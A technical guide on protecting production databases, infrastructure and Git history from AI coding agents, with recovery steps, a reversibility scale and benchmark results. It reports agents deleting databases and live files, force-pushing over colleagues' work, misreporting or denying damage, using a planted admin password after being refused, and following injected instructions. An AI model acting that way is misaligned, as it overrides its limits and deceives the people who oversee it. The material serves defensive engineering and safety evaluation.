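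In its rebuttal, Amazon neither denies that Kiro was involved nor gives its own account of what the agent did. It told reporters that AI's involvement was a coincidence. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the employee had "broader permissions than expected". The reported deletion and Amazon's explanation could both be true, since an agent can choose a destructive repair only if its permissions allow it. The report of the deletion relies on anonymous sources.

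If the sources are right, the repair took 13 hours even though the team could rebuild what had been deleted. Neither side mentions lost data. Amazon has since required a second person's review for production access.

### Settings that refuse a deletion

If a resource has `prevent_destroy` set, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy it. For the shop, this would have stopped the encryption edit and any `terraform destroy`. The rule exists only in the Terraform files, so removing the whole database block also removes the rule, and HashiCorp confirms that Terraform then destroys the database. The same happens if an agent renames the block without a `moved` block. An agent can also delete the rule after reading about it in Terraform's error message. The rule doesn't prevent deletions through AWS's website or command-line tool, because those don't involve Terraform.

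Deletion protection is a setting on the RDS database itself. According to AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018), it applies to the website, the command-line tool and the API. It would therefore stop a deletion by any route until somebody turns it off, which takes one command:

```
aws rds modify-db-instance --db-instance-identifier shop \
  --no-deletion-protection --apply-immediately
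```

An account with permission to delete databases can often turn off their deletion protection too. Grigorev made the same point about his own protections, which he values because they prevent accidents. Deletion protection also doesn't cover the rows, so an agent can still empty every table in a protected database.

`prevent_destroy` makes Terraform stop with an error before it changes anything. With deletion protection alone, `terraform destroy` may already have removed the servers by the time AWS rejects the request to delete the database. The shop would then be offline but would keep its data, so it makes sense to use both settings.

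### Copies that outlast the resource

RDS can take a final snapshot when it deletes a database, and according to AWS's *Retaining automated backups*, this snapshot doesn't expire. Terraform requests one by default, but many sample configurations set `skip_final_snapshot = true` to make test databases easy to remove, and an agent may copy that line into production. Changing it back before a destroy has no effect unless the change is applied first, because Terraform uses the last applied value. RDS also can't take a final snapshot of an instance in certain failed states.

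The person deleting a database can choose to keep its automated backups, except with one type of database cluster. AWS explains that these backups last for the retention period that applied when the database was deleted. AWS's pages seem to contradict each other on whether RDS keeps automated backups after a deletion. It does according to a help page, but it deletes them according to the API reference. The result depends on an option in the request, and Terraform deletes the backups unless the files contain `delete_automated_backups = false`. Somebody can also remove retained backups with one command, as AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups* shows.

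Suppose an agent deletes the shop's database at 14:00. These copies would each miss a different number of orders:

| Copy | Orders missing after a restore |
|---|---|
| Final snapshot | None |
| Retained automated backups, which include a log of changes up to about five minutes before | About 25 |
| Nightly copy in another AWS account, made at 02:00 | 3,600 |

In every case the shop is closed until the restore finishes.

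Restoring the nightly copy from another account loses the most orders, but that copy is the one most likely to survive a mistake. If the agent's credentials work only in the production account, it can't change or delete the copy. This protection fails if the same terminal also holds a login for the backup account. It also fails if the copy is encrypted with a key from the production account and somebody deletes that key, so the copy needs its own key in the backup account. The job also has to keep several nights' copies, or a copy of a damaged database will replace the last good one.

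### Buckets, keys and the state file

With versioning on, deleting a file from an S3 bucket hides it behind a marker, and removing the marker brings the file back. Overwriting a file also keeps the old version. Somebody with enough rights can still delete the versions, and a cleanup rule may remove old ones after a set number of days. AWS won't delete a bucket that still contains anything, but with `force_destroy = true` Terraform empties the bucket first, including old versions, so a reviewer should question that line on any production bucket.

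AWS never deletes a customer's encryption key immediately. A deletion request starts a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, 30 by default, during which anyone with the right permission can cancel the deletion. The key doesn't work during the wait, so a program that needs it fails while the team can still cancel. But a key that protects only old backups may cause no error during the wait, because nobody opens those backups. An alert for every key waiting for deletion would catch this case. Terraform's plan lists the key among the resources to destroy but doesn't show that the backups depend on it.

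Keeping the state file in shared storage would have prevented the first mistake in the DataTalks.Club case. Terraform would have found the existing platform from the new computer, and it would normally have ignored an old state file in the working folder. If the storage keeps old versions, the team can also return to an earlier state file after a bad edit, although that file won't list anything Terraform has created since. If the team loses the file completely, the cloud resources keep running, and somebody can register them again one by one with `terraform import`.

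Shared state does nothing against a destroy command that works as designed. It even makes sure that the command finds everything in the project. The shop can limit this by giving the database a Terraform project and a state file of its own. To move the database out of the existing project, somebody replaces its block with this one:

```
removed {
  from = aws_db_instance.shop
  lifecycle {
    destroy = false
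  }
}
```

When Terraform applies this change, it removes the database from its list of managed resources but leaves it running. The new project then imports the database. Before applying either change, the team should check that the plan destroys nothing. After both changes, `terraform destroy` in the website's project deletes the servers and load balancers but not the database.

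## Recovering Git history after it has been rewritten or deleted

The shop keeps its Terraform files, migrations and program code in one Git repository, and an agent can rewrite that repository's history with a single command. A force push, which replaces a branch on the shared server with a different history, hides commits but rarely erases them immediately, so a team that acts within a few days can normally recover them all.

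### Why the old commits still exist

A commit contains a saved version of the project's files, its author, date and message, and the id of the commit before it, called its parent. Git calculates the commit's id from all of this, so changing any of it produces a new commit with a different id. A branch is only a name that points to one commit. Git moves the name forward with each new commit and finds the older ones by following the parent ids.

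A hard reset moves a branch name to another commit. *Maintenance and Data Recovery*, a section of Git's online textbook, demonstrates this on a branch with five commits. After `git reset --hard 1a410ef`, the branch ends at the third commit and the log shows only the first three. The other two still exist, but no branch leads to them.

To get them back, the user needs the id of the fifth commit. Git keeps it in the reflog, a list of the commits that HEAD (the commit currently checked out) or a branch has pointed to. In the example, `git reflog` shows the id `ab1afef` just below the entry for the reset. The command `git branch recover-branch ab1afef` creates a branch at that commit, which also recovers the fourth commit because it is the fifth's parent.

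According to Git's reference page, a reflog records changes in the local repository, so every copy has its own. Wizard Zines' *the reflog* notes that deleting a branch also deletes its reflog, although HEAD's reflog still lists the branch's commits if somebody had checked them out on that computer. It adds that the reflog doesn't include dropped stashes, which are edits the user had put aside. The last resort is `git fsck --full`, which lists stored commits and files that nothing else points to.

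### Undoing a force push without losing newer work

Suppose the shop's shared branch, `main`, has five commits, and Emil pushed the last three. An agent on another computer has a copy that ends at commit 2. It adds commit 6 and tries to push. The server rejects the push because it would drop Emil's commits, so the agent pushes again with `--force`.

| Time | Event | Commits on the shared `main` |
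|---|---|---|
| 13:59 | Before the force push | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 14:00 | The agent force-pushes | 1, 2, 6 |
| 15:00 | Dara, back from holiday, updates her copy and pushes a commit | 1, 2, 6, 7 |
| 16:00 | Emil notices that his work is missing | 1, 2, 6, 7 |

Emil could run `git push --force` with his own copy. That would restore commits 3 to 5 but remove Dara's commit and the agent's from the branch. These steps keep everything:

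1. Ask everyone, including the agent, to stop pushing to `main`.
2. Find the id of commit 5. On Emil's computer, `git reflog show origin/main` lists the commits at which his copy has seen the server's branch end. If his computer isn't available, the agent's session log may help, because Git prints the old and new ids after a force push. GitHub also keeps a record of force pushes.
3. Give the old commit a name, and push that name to the server. This changes nothing on `main`.
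4. Compare the two histories. `git log origin/main..rescue` should list commits 3 to 5, and `git log rescue..origin/main` should list 6 and 7.
5. Merge the old history into the current one and push the result without `--force`.
6. Run `git fetch` and then `git log origin/main..rescue` again. If it prints nothing, every old commit is back on `main`.

If the id is `8d2f1c4`, steps 3 and 5 look like this:

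```
git branch rescue 8d2f1c4
git push origin rescue

git fetch origin
git switch -c repair origin/main
git merge rescue
git push origin repair:main
```

If Emil and the agent changed the same lines, the merge stops and a person has to choose. Either way, somebody should run the tests before the last command, since changes can merge cleanly and still not work together.

If the agent rewrote Emil's commits instead of leaving them out, for example by combining all three into one, a merge would put his work in the branch twice and might cause conflicts. In that case, the second list in step 4 includes a commit with Emil's changes. Instead of merging, the team then starts from `rescue`, copies over only the new commits with `git cherry-pick`, and replaces `main` with another force push, which it has to announce.

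If the agent deleted a branch on the server, the team needs only the first three steps, with the branch's old name in place of `rescue`.

### How long Git and GitHub keep old commits

According to the manual for Git 2.55 (June 2026), reflog entries expire by default after 90 days, or after 30 days if the branch no longer contains the commit. By default, cleanup deletes a commit only when it is more than two weeks old and no branch, tag or reflog entry leads to it. The textbook gives "a few months" instead of two weeks, so the manual's shorter figure is safer for planning.

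A commit hidden by a hard reset is safe for at least 30 days on the computer where the reset happened. It often lasts longer, because automatic cleanup starts only when the repository has around 6,700 loose objects (pieces of data stored individually) or more than 50 pack files. A dropped stash has less protection. The next cleanup can delete a stash made three weeks ago, even if it was dropped today. Ordinary Git commands can start that cleanup, so it is best to copy the whole repository folder before searching for lost work.

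An agent asked to free disk space can cut these periods to zero:

```
git reflog expire --expire=now --expire-unreachable=now --all
git gc --prune=now
```

Together, the two commands permanently delete every commit in that copy that no branch, tag or other name leads to. Neither command changes the files the developer can see or removes anything from a branch.

GitHub's activity view lists pushes, merges, force pushes and branch changes, with the user responsible for each. According to GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository*, a user can filter the list by "Force pushes" and click "Compare changes" to see what a push replaced. If no computer has the old commit, GitHub's API can create a branch from its full ID. The team should do this as soon as possible, because GitHub does not guarantee how long it will keep a commit that is outside every branch. A plain Git server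 that a team runs itself has no such list, and it keeps no reflog unless someone turns it on with the `core.logAllRefUpdates` setting.

According to GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository*, a deleted repository can be restored for 90 days, though it may take up to an hour to appear in the list of those available. After restoring it, the team has to set its access permissions again. If any other repository in the same family of forks (copies under other accounts) still exists, the owner has to ask GitHub's support staff to restore the deleted one. On GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run themselves, GitHub warns that a restored repository also lacks its release attachments, which would include any finished builds attached to releases.

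### What Git cannot bring back

| Loss | Where to look | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Edits never staged or committed, then discarded by a hard reset | Perhaps the editor's history or the agent's checkpoints | One-way in Git |
| Untracked files (files never added to Git) deleted by `git clean` | The same | One-way in Git |
| Edits staged with `git add` but never committed | `git fsck`, which finds the contents without the file names | Recoverable with loss for about two weeks |
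| Commits that existed only in one repository, now deleted | A backup of that disk | One-way without the backup |
| History that somebody purged from every copy | Nowhere | One-way |

`git clean -fd` deletes untracked files and folders. With `-x`, it also deletes files the project tells Git to ignore, which often include local passwords and test databases. `git clean -nd` lists what would be deleted without deleting anything, so a reviewer can ask the agent to run that first, adding `-x` if the real command will include it.

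### The 48,218 files deleted in 103 seconds

All the recovery methods described so far depend on the `.git` folder inside the project, where Git stores its data. In September 2026 a developer reported that a script written by Claude Code had deleted most of that folder along with the project's files.

TechRadar's *I broke something* reports that the developer had asked the agent for 11 repairs to a set of programs that analysed historical stock option prices. The agent was to work only on copies. Ten repairs went smoothly. The eleventh involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another place on the disk. These led back to the live files.

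The existing script could not refresh the mirror, so the agent wrote its own cleanup script. According to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, the new script protected top-level junctions but not those in subfolders. It followed the unprotected junctions into the live project and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. About 7,300 were old mirror files that the agent was supposed to delete, and the other 48,218 were live.

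The deletion affected the `objects`, `refs` and `logs` folders inside `.git`, which hold the stored contents, the branch names and the reflog. Git could still print thousands of file names because the index, its list of tracked files, survived, but it could not restore any contents. The developer had no copy on GitHub or a similar service.

The account comes from a single Reddit post, which the developer has since deleted, and neither article cites an independent examination of the computer. The cause is plausible, because a deletion script that follows junctions will delete the files they point to. A list of forbidden Git commands would not have stopped the script, since it deleted files directly. In the archived copy of the post, the developer wrote, "I was not properly using GitHub". If the developer had pushed the day before, the files would have been recoverable with the loss of one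 day's work.

### When an undo removes the wrong commit

Waghmare and Sufi tested the Git tools that agents can call and found that even a small undo can go wrong. Their test program undid each commit with `git reset --soft HEAD~1`, a soft reset that moves the branch back by one commit without changing the files or the staging area (the changes selected for the next commit).

After an ordinary commit, the soft reset restored the branch, the staging area and the files exactly, even when the staged version of a file differed from the one on disk.

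In another test, the agent's tool made the final commit of a pending merge, and the soft reset undid it. The merged files came back, but the three small files in which Git records an unfinished merge did not. The next commit would therefore be an ordinary one with a single parent, and Git would have no record that the other branch had been merged. Merging that branch again could bring back conflicts that somebody had already resolved. The original merge commit should still be in the reflog, so the team can move the branch forward to it.

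In a third test a colleague committed after the agent. `HEAD~1` means the parent of whichever commit is newest, so the reset removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's mistake in place. The colleague's file stayed on disk. A guard that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the newest refused to run the undo, and the colleague's commit survived. In a script the guard takes one line:

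```
test "$(git rev-parse HEAD)" = "$AGENT_COMMIT" && git reset --soft HEAD~1
```

On a shared branch, `git revert <faulty-commit-id>` is the better choice because it keeps later commits and doesn't require a force-push.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested a tool that clears the staging area. Adding the file again restored the earlier selection only if the whole file had been staged. If the user had staged only some of the edits, adding the file again staged all of them. The Git tests were as small as the SQLite tests, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents run into such situations either.

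### A leaked password stays leaked

Git keeps old commits, which is a problem for a team that needs to remove one. Suppose an agent pushes a commit containing the production database password, then notices the mistake, removes the commit and force-pushes. The password is gone from the branch, but anyone who copied the repository in between has it, and GitHub's activity view still links to the replaced commit. When GitHub introduced that view in 2023, a developer quoted by DevClass objected that some users force-push to remove API keys.

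The only reliable remedy is to replace the password. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* advises users to consider any data in a pushed commit compromised, and to replace any password or key they committed. The team should replace the password before cleaning up the history, and then check the database's logs for logins it can't explain.

Purging the history as well makes sense for data that nobody can replace, such as a file of customer addresses. ramimac.me's *Removing sensitive data from a Github repository* (2022) describes the procedure. Colleagues first push any branches and commits that exist only on their computers. One person then makes a mirror copy of the repository, backs it up, removes the file from every commit with `git filter-repo`, and force-pushes all branches. The backup still contains the addresses, so it needs a deletion date.

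Even then, GitHub warns that the old commits may still be accessible in clones and forks, in cached pages that anyone with the commit's id can open, and through pull requests that refer to them. The team cannot delete the copies on other people's computers. A colleague who merges an old copy and pushes the result would put the addresses back on the server, so everybody should delete their old copies and download the repository again.

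### What a code rollback needs from the repository

To redeploy an earlier version, a team needs either the finished build or the commit it was built from. A force push doesn't affect builds stored outside the repository, so the team can still use them to roll back. If the team deletes builds after 14 days and the faulty change is 20 days old, the last good build is gone and the team needs the commit. The deployment record usually includes the commit's ID, so the team can find the commit even if no branch contains it, as long as some copy of the repository still does.

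A tag makes this more dependable. It is a name that stays on one commit, and cleanup never deletes a commit that a tag leads to. The release script can add one each time:

```
git tag deployed-2026-10-20 8d2f1c4
git push origin deployed-2026-10-20
```

Purging a file from Git history gives a new id to every commit from the file's first appearance onwards. The deployment record then points to commits that are no longer on any branch. `git filter-repo` writes a list of old and new ids, which the team should save with the record.

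Replacing a leaked password can also block a rollback. If the password was written in the code, every earlier build contains it and will fail to log in to the database once the password changes. The team should move the password to a setting outside the code and treat the first release with that change as the oldest version it can return to.

### Settings that protect shared branches

GitHub and similar services let a team protect a branch. The server then rejects force pushes to the branch and attempts to delete it, whichever computer they come from. An administrator can lift the protection, and ramimac.me's procedure requires this before the purged history is pushed. The agent's login should therefore not have administrator rights, and somebody has to turn the protection back on after a purge. On a plain Git server, the settings `receive.denyNonFastForwards` and `receive.denyDeletes` block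 force pushes and deletions.

For branches without protection, `git push --force-with-lease` is safer than `--force` because it replaces the server's branch only if that branch still ends at the commit the local copy last recorded for it. In the shop's example, the agent's copy had recorded commit 2 and the server was at commit 5, so Git would have rejected the push. But if the agent had run `git fetch` just beforehand, its copy would have recorded commit 5 and the push would have gone through, even though nobody had looked at Emil's work. A program that fetches in the background has the same effect.

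Giving the agent its own branch limits most accidents to the agent's commits. Emil and Dara never build on that branch, so the agent can rewrite it freely. The agent's work reaches `main` through a merge. The team still has to protect `main` and any release branches, because a login that can push to one branch can usually push to every unprotected branch.

A separate clone on another machine or in an isolated container protects the original `.git` folder from an agent, as long as the agent can't reach the developer's own folder from there. A separate branch doesn't protect it, and neither does a Git worktree (a second working folder that many coding tools create for agents), because both use the same stored history. Before an agent starts in a folder that people also use, developers can list unpushed commits on local branches with `git log --branches --not --remotes` and check for uncommitted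 work with `git status`.

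## Deciding which production changes an AI agent may make alone

An agent can rewrite anything on its own Git branch without harming anyone else's work. Few production changes are as well contained, so a team should decide beforehand who runs each kind. The team can let the agent make the change alone and report afterwards. It can instead have the agent prepare the change, for example by writing the migration and testing it on staging, and leave the final command to a person. Or it can have a person run the change, but only after somebody has rehearsed the restore.

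### Four questions about a proposed change

The answers should come from the generated SQL, the saved Terraform plan or the list of commits that a push would replace, not just from the agent's summary.

1. Can the team list everything the change will do? If not, it waits.
2. Does it delete or overwrite something that production holds the only copy of, such as column values, a disk or an encryption key? If so, it waits.
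3. Does it send out anything that nobody can recall, such as an email or a published package, or could it interrupt the service? If so, a person runs it.
4. Is there a tested undo that keeps later work and stays available until somebody is likely to notice a fault? If so, the agent may act. If not, a person runs it.

If any part of a change has to wait, the whole change waits. For example, a migration that adds two columns and drops one has to wait because of the dropped column.

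An undo that expires passes the fourth question only if somebody will check the result before the deadline. PlanetScale's 30-minute revert window may be long enough at 10:00 on a Tuesday, when staff would report a broken page within minutes, but not at 17:00 on a Friday.

### Six changes sorted

| Change | Who runs it | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Add a column that may stay empty | The agent | A person runs it if the script could lock the table for long |
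| Deploy a new version | The agent | A person runs it if nobody has tested the rollback, or if it changes charges or emails |
| Backfill a new column | The agent | It waits if it overwrites existing values |
| Drop a column | A person, after a rehearsed restore | Nothing, while the column holds data |
| Apply a Terraform plan with one replacement | A person | It waits if the resource stores data or is an encryption key |
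| Force push to a shared branch | A person | The agent may do it on its own branch |

Permission to add an empty column doesn't include permission to remove it later. If customers have since entered delivery notes in it, for example, dropping the column would delete them, so the agent needs separate permission.

An agent may deploy alone if the release has passed a rollback test and goes out as a canary deployment that rolls back automatically. A version that starts saving shopping carts as JSON fails that test unless a Prepare release came first. If the release command also runs migrations, the team has to classify the migrations separately.

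An agent could safely have run the shop's name backfill on its own, even the faulty first version, because the original names stayed in place. The price rise overwrites live prices, so it can run only after the table of saved prices exists and the reverse script has worked on a copy of the database.

Dropping a column waits until no program reads it, a copy exists outside the agent's reach and somebody has rehearsed the restore.

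For a Terraform plan, a person first checks which resource Terraform would replace. If it is a server, she can run the saved plan when traffic is low. The encryption edit would have had to wait until the team had migrated the data using a snapshot.

An agent whose ordinary push fails should merge instead of force-pushing. If a shared branch needs replacing, the agent can save the old commits under another name and list the ones the force push would drop. A person then checks the list and pushes.

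### A published scale, and a replay of 2,158 runs

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes, each with a suggested policy:

| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent can write back a recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
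| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

Changes to access rights, passwords and availability also belong to R3. A call gets the class of its worst effect, and an unknown tool counts as R4. The rules lower a call's class only if the command matches a narrowly described form. For example, a database call that starts with `SELECT` isn't necessarily harmless, because the query may run a function that writes data.

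The scale describes what the agent itself can undo. Even if a colleague can restore a dropped column from a rehearsed backup, the drop is still R3 at best. The scale also leaves out severity, which Waghmare and Sufi want teams to judge separately. Charging 2 million customers the wrong amount may be compensable, since the shop can refund them, but no shop should let an agent risk it without asking.

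With AI help, the researchers labelled 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to agents. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148. His ratings matched the labels on only 75 tools, and were stricter on 67 and more lenient on six. The two sets of ratings differed most on the restorable class, which would let an agent change something alone. The labels put 31 of the sampled tools in that class, but Sufi put only two there. He approved 139 of his ratings in batches from an AI's suggestions, so the mismatch doesn't show which set is right. Some disagreements came from different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it, so colleagues who sort a change differently should compare those assumptions first.

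To test the scale as a gate, Waghmare and Sufi used records of 2,158 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on two agent benchmarks. Their program counted the recorded calls at which a gate would have stopped to ask a person, without running the agent again. Of the 2,158 runs, 949 contained an attacker's planted instruction and 1,209 were harmless. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of them the researchers could tell which call had carried it out.

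| Gate | Attack actions stopped, of 29 | Approval requests in the harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only for high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask for every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility gate | 29 | 1,904 |

Once the agent has read data, the reversibility gate treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. The gate stops 11 more attack actions than the simple rule only because it counts reading a web page as such a call, since a request to a website can carry data to the site's owner. If the gate treats web reading as ordinary reading, it stops 18 attack actions, the same as the simple rule.

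For database and infrastructure changes, the replay therefore gives little reason to prefer five classes to a rule that asks before every write. Neither benchmark tests migrations or Terraform plans, and results from one older model may not hold for current ones. In the replay, the reversibility gate would have interrupted at least once in 651 of the 770 harmless runs that the agent had completed successfully.

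### How often agents take harmful or destructive actions

Published rates run from 0% to over 80%, mainly because the tests measure different things.

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in simulated software projects, each in an isolated container and each with a hazard. In 289 tasks, an attacker has hidden instructions in the project's files or in a tool's output. In 186 tasks without an attacker, an obvious way of doing the job is dangerous, such as resetting a whole database when a small migration would do. In the other 241, something in the project, such as a README file, contains a warning against what the user asks for. Fixed rules check the commands and their effects for harm, and a language model looks for cases the rules miss.

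Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of harm, 54.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 63.9% and the 11 open models at 71.0% to 84.7%. These percentages leave out runs in which the model failed harmlessly or refused without good reason. Counting every run, Opus 4.6 caused harm in about 47%. The average across models was 68.3% in tasks without an attacker and 70.1% in tasks with one. It was highest, at 82.5%, in tasks where the project contained a warning.

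An ordinary working week contains far fewer traps than this benchmark, so a team shouldn't expect harm in half of its agent's tasks. Hu and colleagues also count leaked data and loosened permissions as harm, and they note that their containers lack the access controls of a real production system. On a sample of 100 tasks, two other agent programs had similar average rates, although neither was Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The result about warnings is probably the most useful for sorting changes, because it means that a note saying "production, do not reset" should not be a team's only protection.

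OpenAI found much lower rates in its own test, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model. The models worked in email, messaging, project management and sales programs, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused items. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, took destructive actions at a rate of 2.9%, and GPT-6 Astra at 0.0%. When the models also received a confirmation policy, which lists the situations in which they must stop and ask the user, all four models tested had a rate of 0.0%.

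A rate that rounds to 0.0% can still be almost one in 2,000. If the shop's agents completed 100 such tasks a day, that rate would mean one destructive action about every 20 days. The listed programs also don't include a database console or Terraform. OpenAI warns that a test without failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings. In its simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval.

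The older model also did damage outside the tests. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot of the model's output stating that it had run destructive tests that cleared database tables. Matt Shumer, a technology investor who had given the agent full access to his Mac, reported losing almost all the files on it to an `rm -rf` command. According to the article, the model's system card had warned that it could treat actions as permitted unless someone had explicitly prohibited them.

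OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the new card, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was in a test, which makes good results harder to interpret.

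OpenAI's figures cover only its own models, but the Wisp, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases involved Claude models. SABER's 54.7% is for Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released on 9 November 2026 according to Anthropic's *Announcements*.

DBA-Bench tests leading models and specialised database agents on 106 PostgreSQL faults and deducts points for unsafe behaviour. Each agent gets one run per fault, which is too few to measure rare accidents. An agent that destroyed data in 1% of its runs would have about a one-in-three chance of completing all 106 without an accident. The newer *DiagDBench* (2026) measures how well agents diagnose and repair database faults, using 454 test cases checked by experts. It reports persistent weaknesses across several agents, but a low score means a poor repair, not necessarily lost data.

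### Five barriers and what they cost

No published error rate for AI agents is low enough, or measured on work similar enough to a real team's, to make technical limits unnecessary. The rules for which changes an agent may make alone also need enforcement, because an agent with unrestricted credentials can ignore them.

**Separate accounts.** The shop needs one database account that only reads, one that writes data and one that changes the schema. In PostgreSQL, a team can limit the writing account to single columns. For the name backfill, two lines are enough:

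```sql
GRANT SELECT ON customers TO agent_write;
GRANT UPDATE (given_name, family_name) ON customers TO agent_write;
```

With this account the agent can fill the new columns, but PostgreSQL rejects any attempt to change `full_name` or delete a customer. Only a table's owner or an administrator can add or drop its columns. The agent never gets the owner's password, so to change the schema it submits a migration file, which the deployment pipeline runs using the owner's account.

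Somebody has to write these permissions for each backfill and remove them afterwards, and they don't prevent wrong values in the permitted columns. In experiments by Kaya and colleagues, using the restricted account on PostgreSQL hardly changed the loss of original rows. Other databases group permissions differently. MongoDB's built-in `readWrite` role allows dropping a collection, and Cassandra's permission to modify data also allows emptying a table. A team should therefore try the forbidden commands on staging.

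**An agent's workspace should contain no production credentials.** Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in an application table. Agents with restricted accounts found and used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a command. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it. Stronger models also look for ways around a refusal. When OpenAI tested models with obstacles such as an "access denied" message, GPT-5.6 Sol tried another route to its goal in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The stakes in that test were mostly low, and the usual safeguards were off.

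The agent should run in a container or under its own user account, without access to the developer's saved logins. Terraform's state file often contains database passwords in plain text, so the pipeline can make the plan and give the agent only the printed result. This isolation takes some set-up work and slows debugging, because the agent can no longer look into the live system.

**Automatic checks on migrations.** A check that searches for `DROP` and `TRUNCATE` would let this statement through:

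```sql
ALTER TABLE customers
  ALTER COLUMN phone TYPE varchar(5) USING left(phone, 5);
```

A migration can lose data by cutting every phone number to five characters. An automated check is safer if it accepts only a few known forms, such as adding an empty column or building an index without blocking writes, and sends everything else to a person, even though some of those migrations will be harmless. The check must also run where the agent can't edit it, because an agent that can change the pipeline's settings can switch the check off.

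Some products use a second language model to check the agent's actions, as in Claude Code's automatic review and the Auto-review feature in Codex. These checks catch dangerous commands that fixed rules don't describe, but they can be wrong. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026), a proposal for agents that modify their own set-up, recommends fixed rules for tool permissions and human review for high-impact changes. It also recommends using trained classifiers to help sort cases, but never as the only protection against an unacceptable outcome.

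A person reviews the exact change that will run. For Terraform, the pipeline saves the plan, a person reads it, and the pipeline applies that file. For a migration, the person approves one commit and the pipeline runs that commit. If somebody changes the infrastructure after the plan is saved, Terraform rejects the plan as out of date and the review starts again.

**Delayed deletion.** The agent can rename a column or mark a disk for deletion, and a job with its own credentials removes it a week later. A week always includes a working day, whereas Railway's 48 hours can fall entirely on a weekend. The shop pays for a week of extra storage, and personal data remains a week longer than it should. The message to the agent should give the deletion date so that the agent doesn't mistake the delay for a failure.

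### People who approve without reading

Anthropic found that users approve nearly all permission prompts, which is a good reason to doubt that human review adds much. The obvious remedy is to prompt less often. Suppose the shop's agent proposes 100 production changes a month: 60 deployments, 20 new columns or indexes, ten backfills, six Terraform plans, three column drops and one force push. If eight deployments and two backfills fail one of the four questions, a person has to review those ten plus the Terraform plans, column drops and force push, or 20 changes in all. At ten minutes each, that takes three hours and 20 minutes a month. Reviewing all 100 with the same care would take almost 17 hours, which hardly anyone would keep up.

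OpenAI's confirmation policy is some evidence that asking at selected moments helps. It reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but GPT-6 Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. These figures don't measure how a tired reviewer would answer, and the replay by Waghmare and Sufi doesn't measure people's answers either.

The form of the approval request probably matters too, although this is a guess about how reviewers behave, not a measured effect. A reviewer who has to type the name of the resource that Terraform will destroy must at least find it in the plan. The agent must also wait for approval before it applies the change. At DataTalks.Club, Alexey Grigorev noticed that the plan was far too long, but the agent was already applying it.

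### Agents that misjudge what can be undone

Replit's agent wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible, and the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed its deletion would affect only staging. In SABER, 47.7% of the harmful runs came from misunderstanding the task and 25.4% from following planted instructions. Even Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the risk only after causing the harm in 9% of its harmful runs. Kaya and colleagues found that at least 4% of agents' damage reports omitted or denied the damage.

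For this reason, the four questions rely on the generated commands and on tests, and the pipeline can answer part of them with fixed rules. The classifier by Waghmare and Sufi gave the expected class in all 738 rule checks, but this shows only that the program follows its own rules. The rules can be wrong, as the 75 matches among 148 ratings suggest. A team can reduce the harm from wrong rules by sending every unfamiliar change to a person or making it wait. It should also move a kind of change to a stricter group whenever its undo fails in a rehearsal.

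### Rules that slow useful work

The drawbacks of strict rules are easiest to see during an incident. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) follows Claude Code as it diagnoses and repairs a series of real database incidents in a large technology company's messaging system. Limited access held the agent back more than its reasoning did. The study covers one agent at one company, but the result fits everyday experience, since nobody can explain a blocked query without seeing what blocks it.

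The study proposes a safe interface for examining the database, a recorder that keeps the history of locks, and a way to replay production events elsewhere. These would let an agent see more without weakening the existing security controls, and the study doesn't recommend giving agents broader rights. The shop can do something similar now by restoring the previous night's backup to a separate server each morning and letting the agent work there. The agent can then test a repair on 2,000,000 real rows, and each restore also tests the backup. The copy contains real customers' data, so it needs the same protection as the original.
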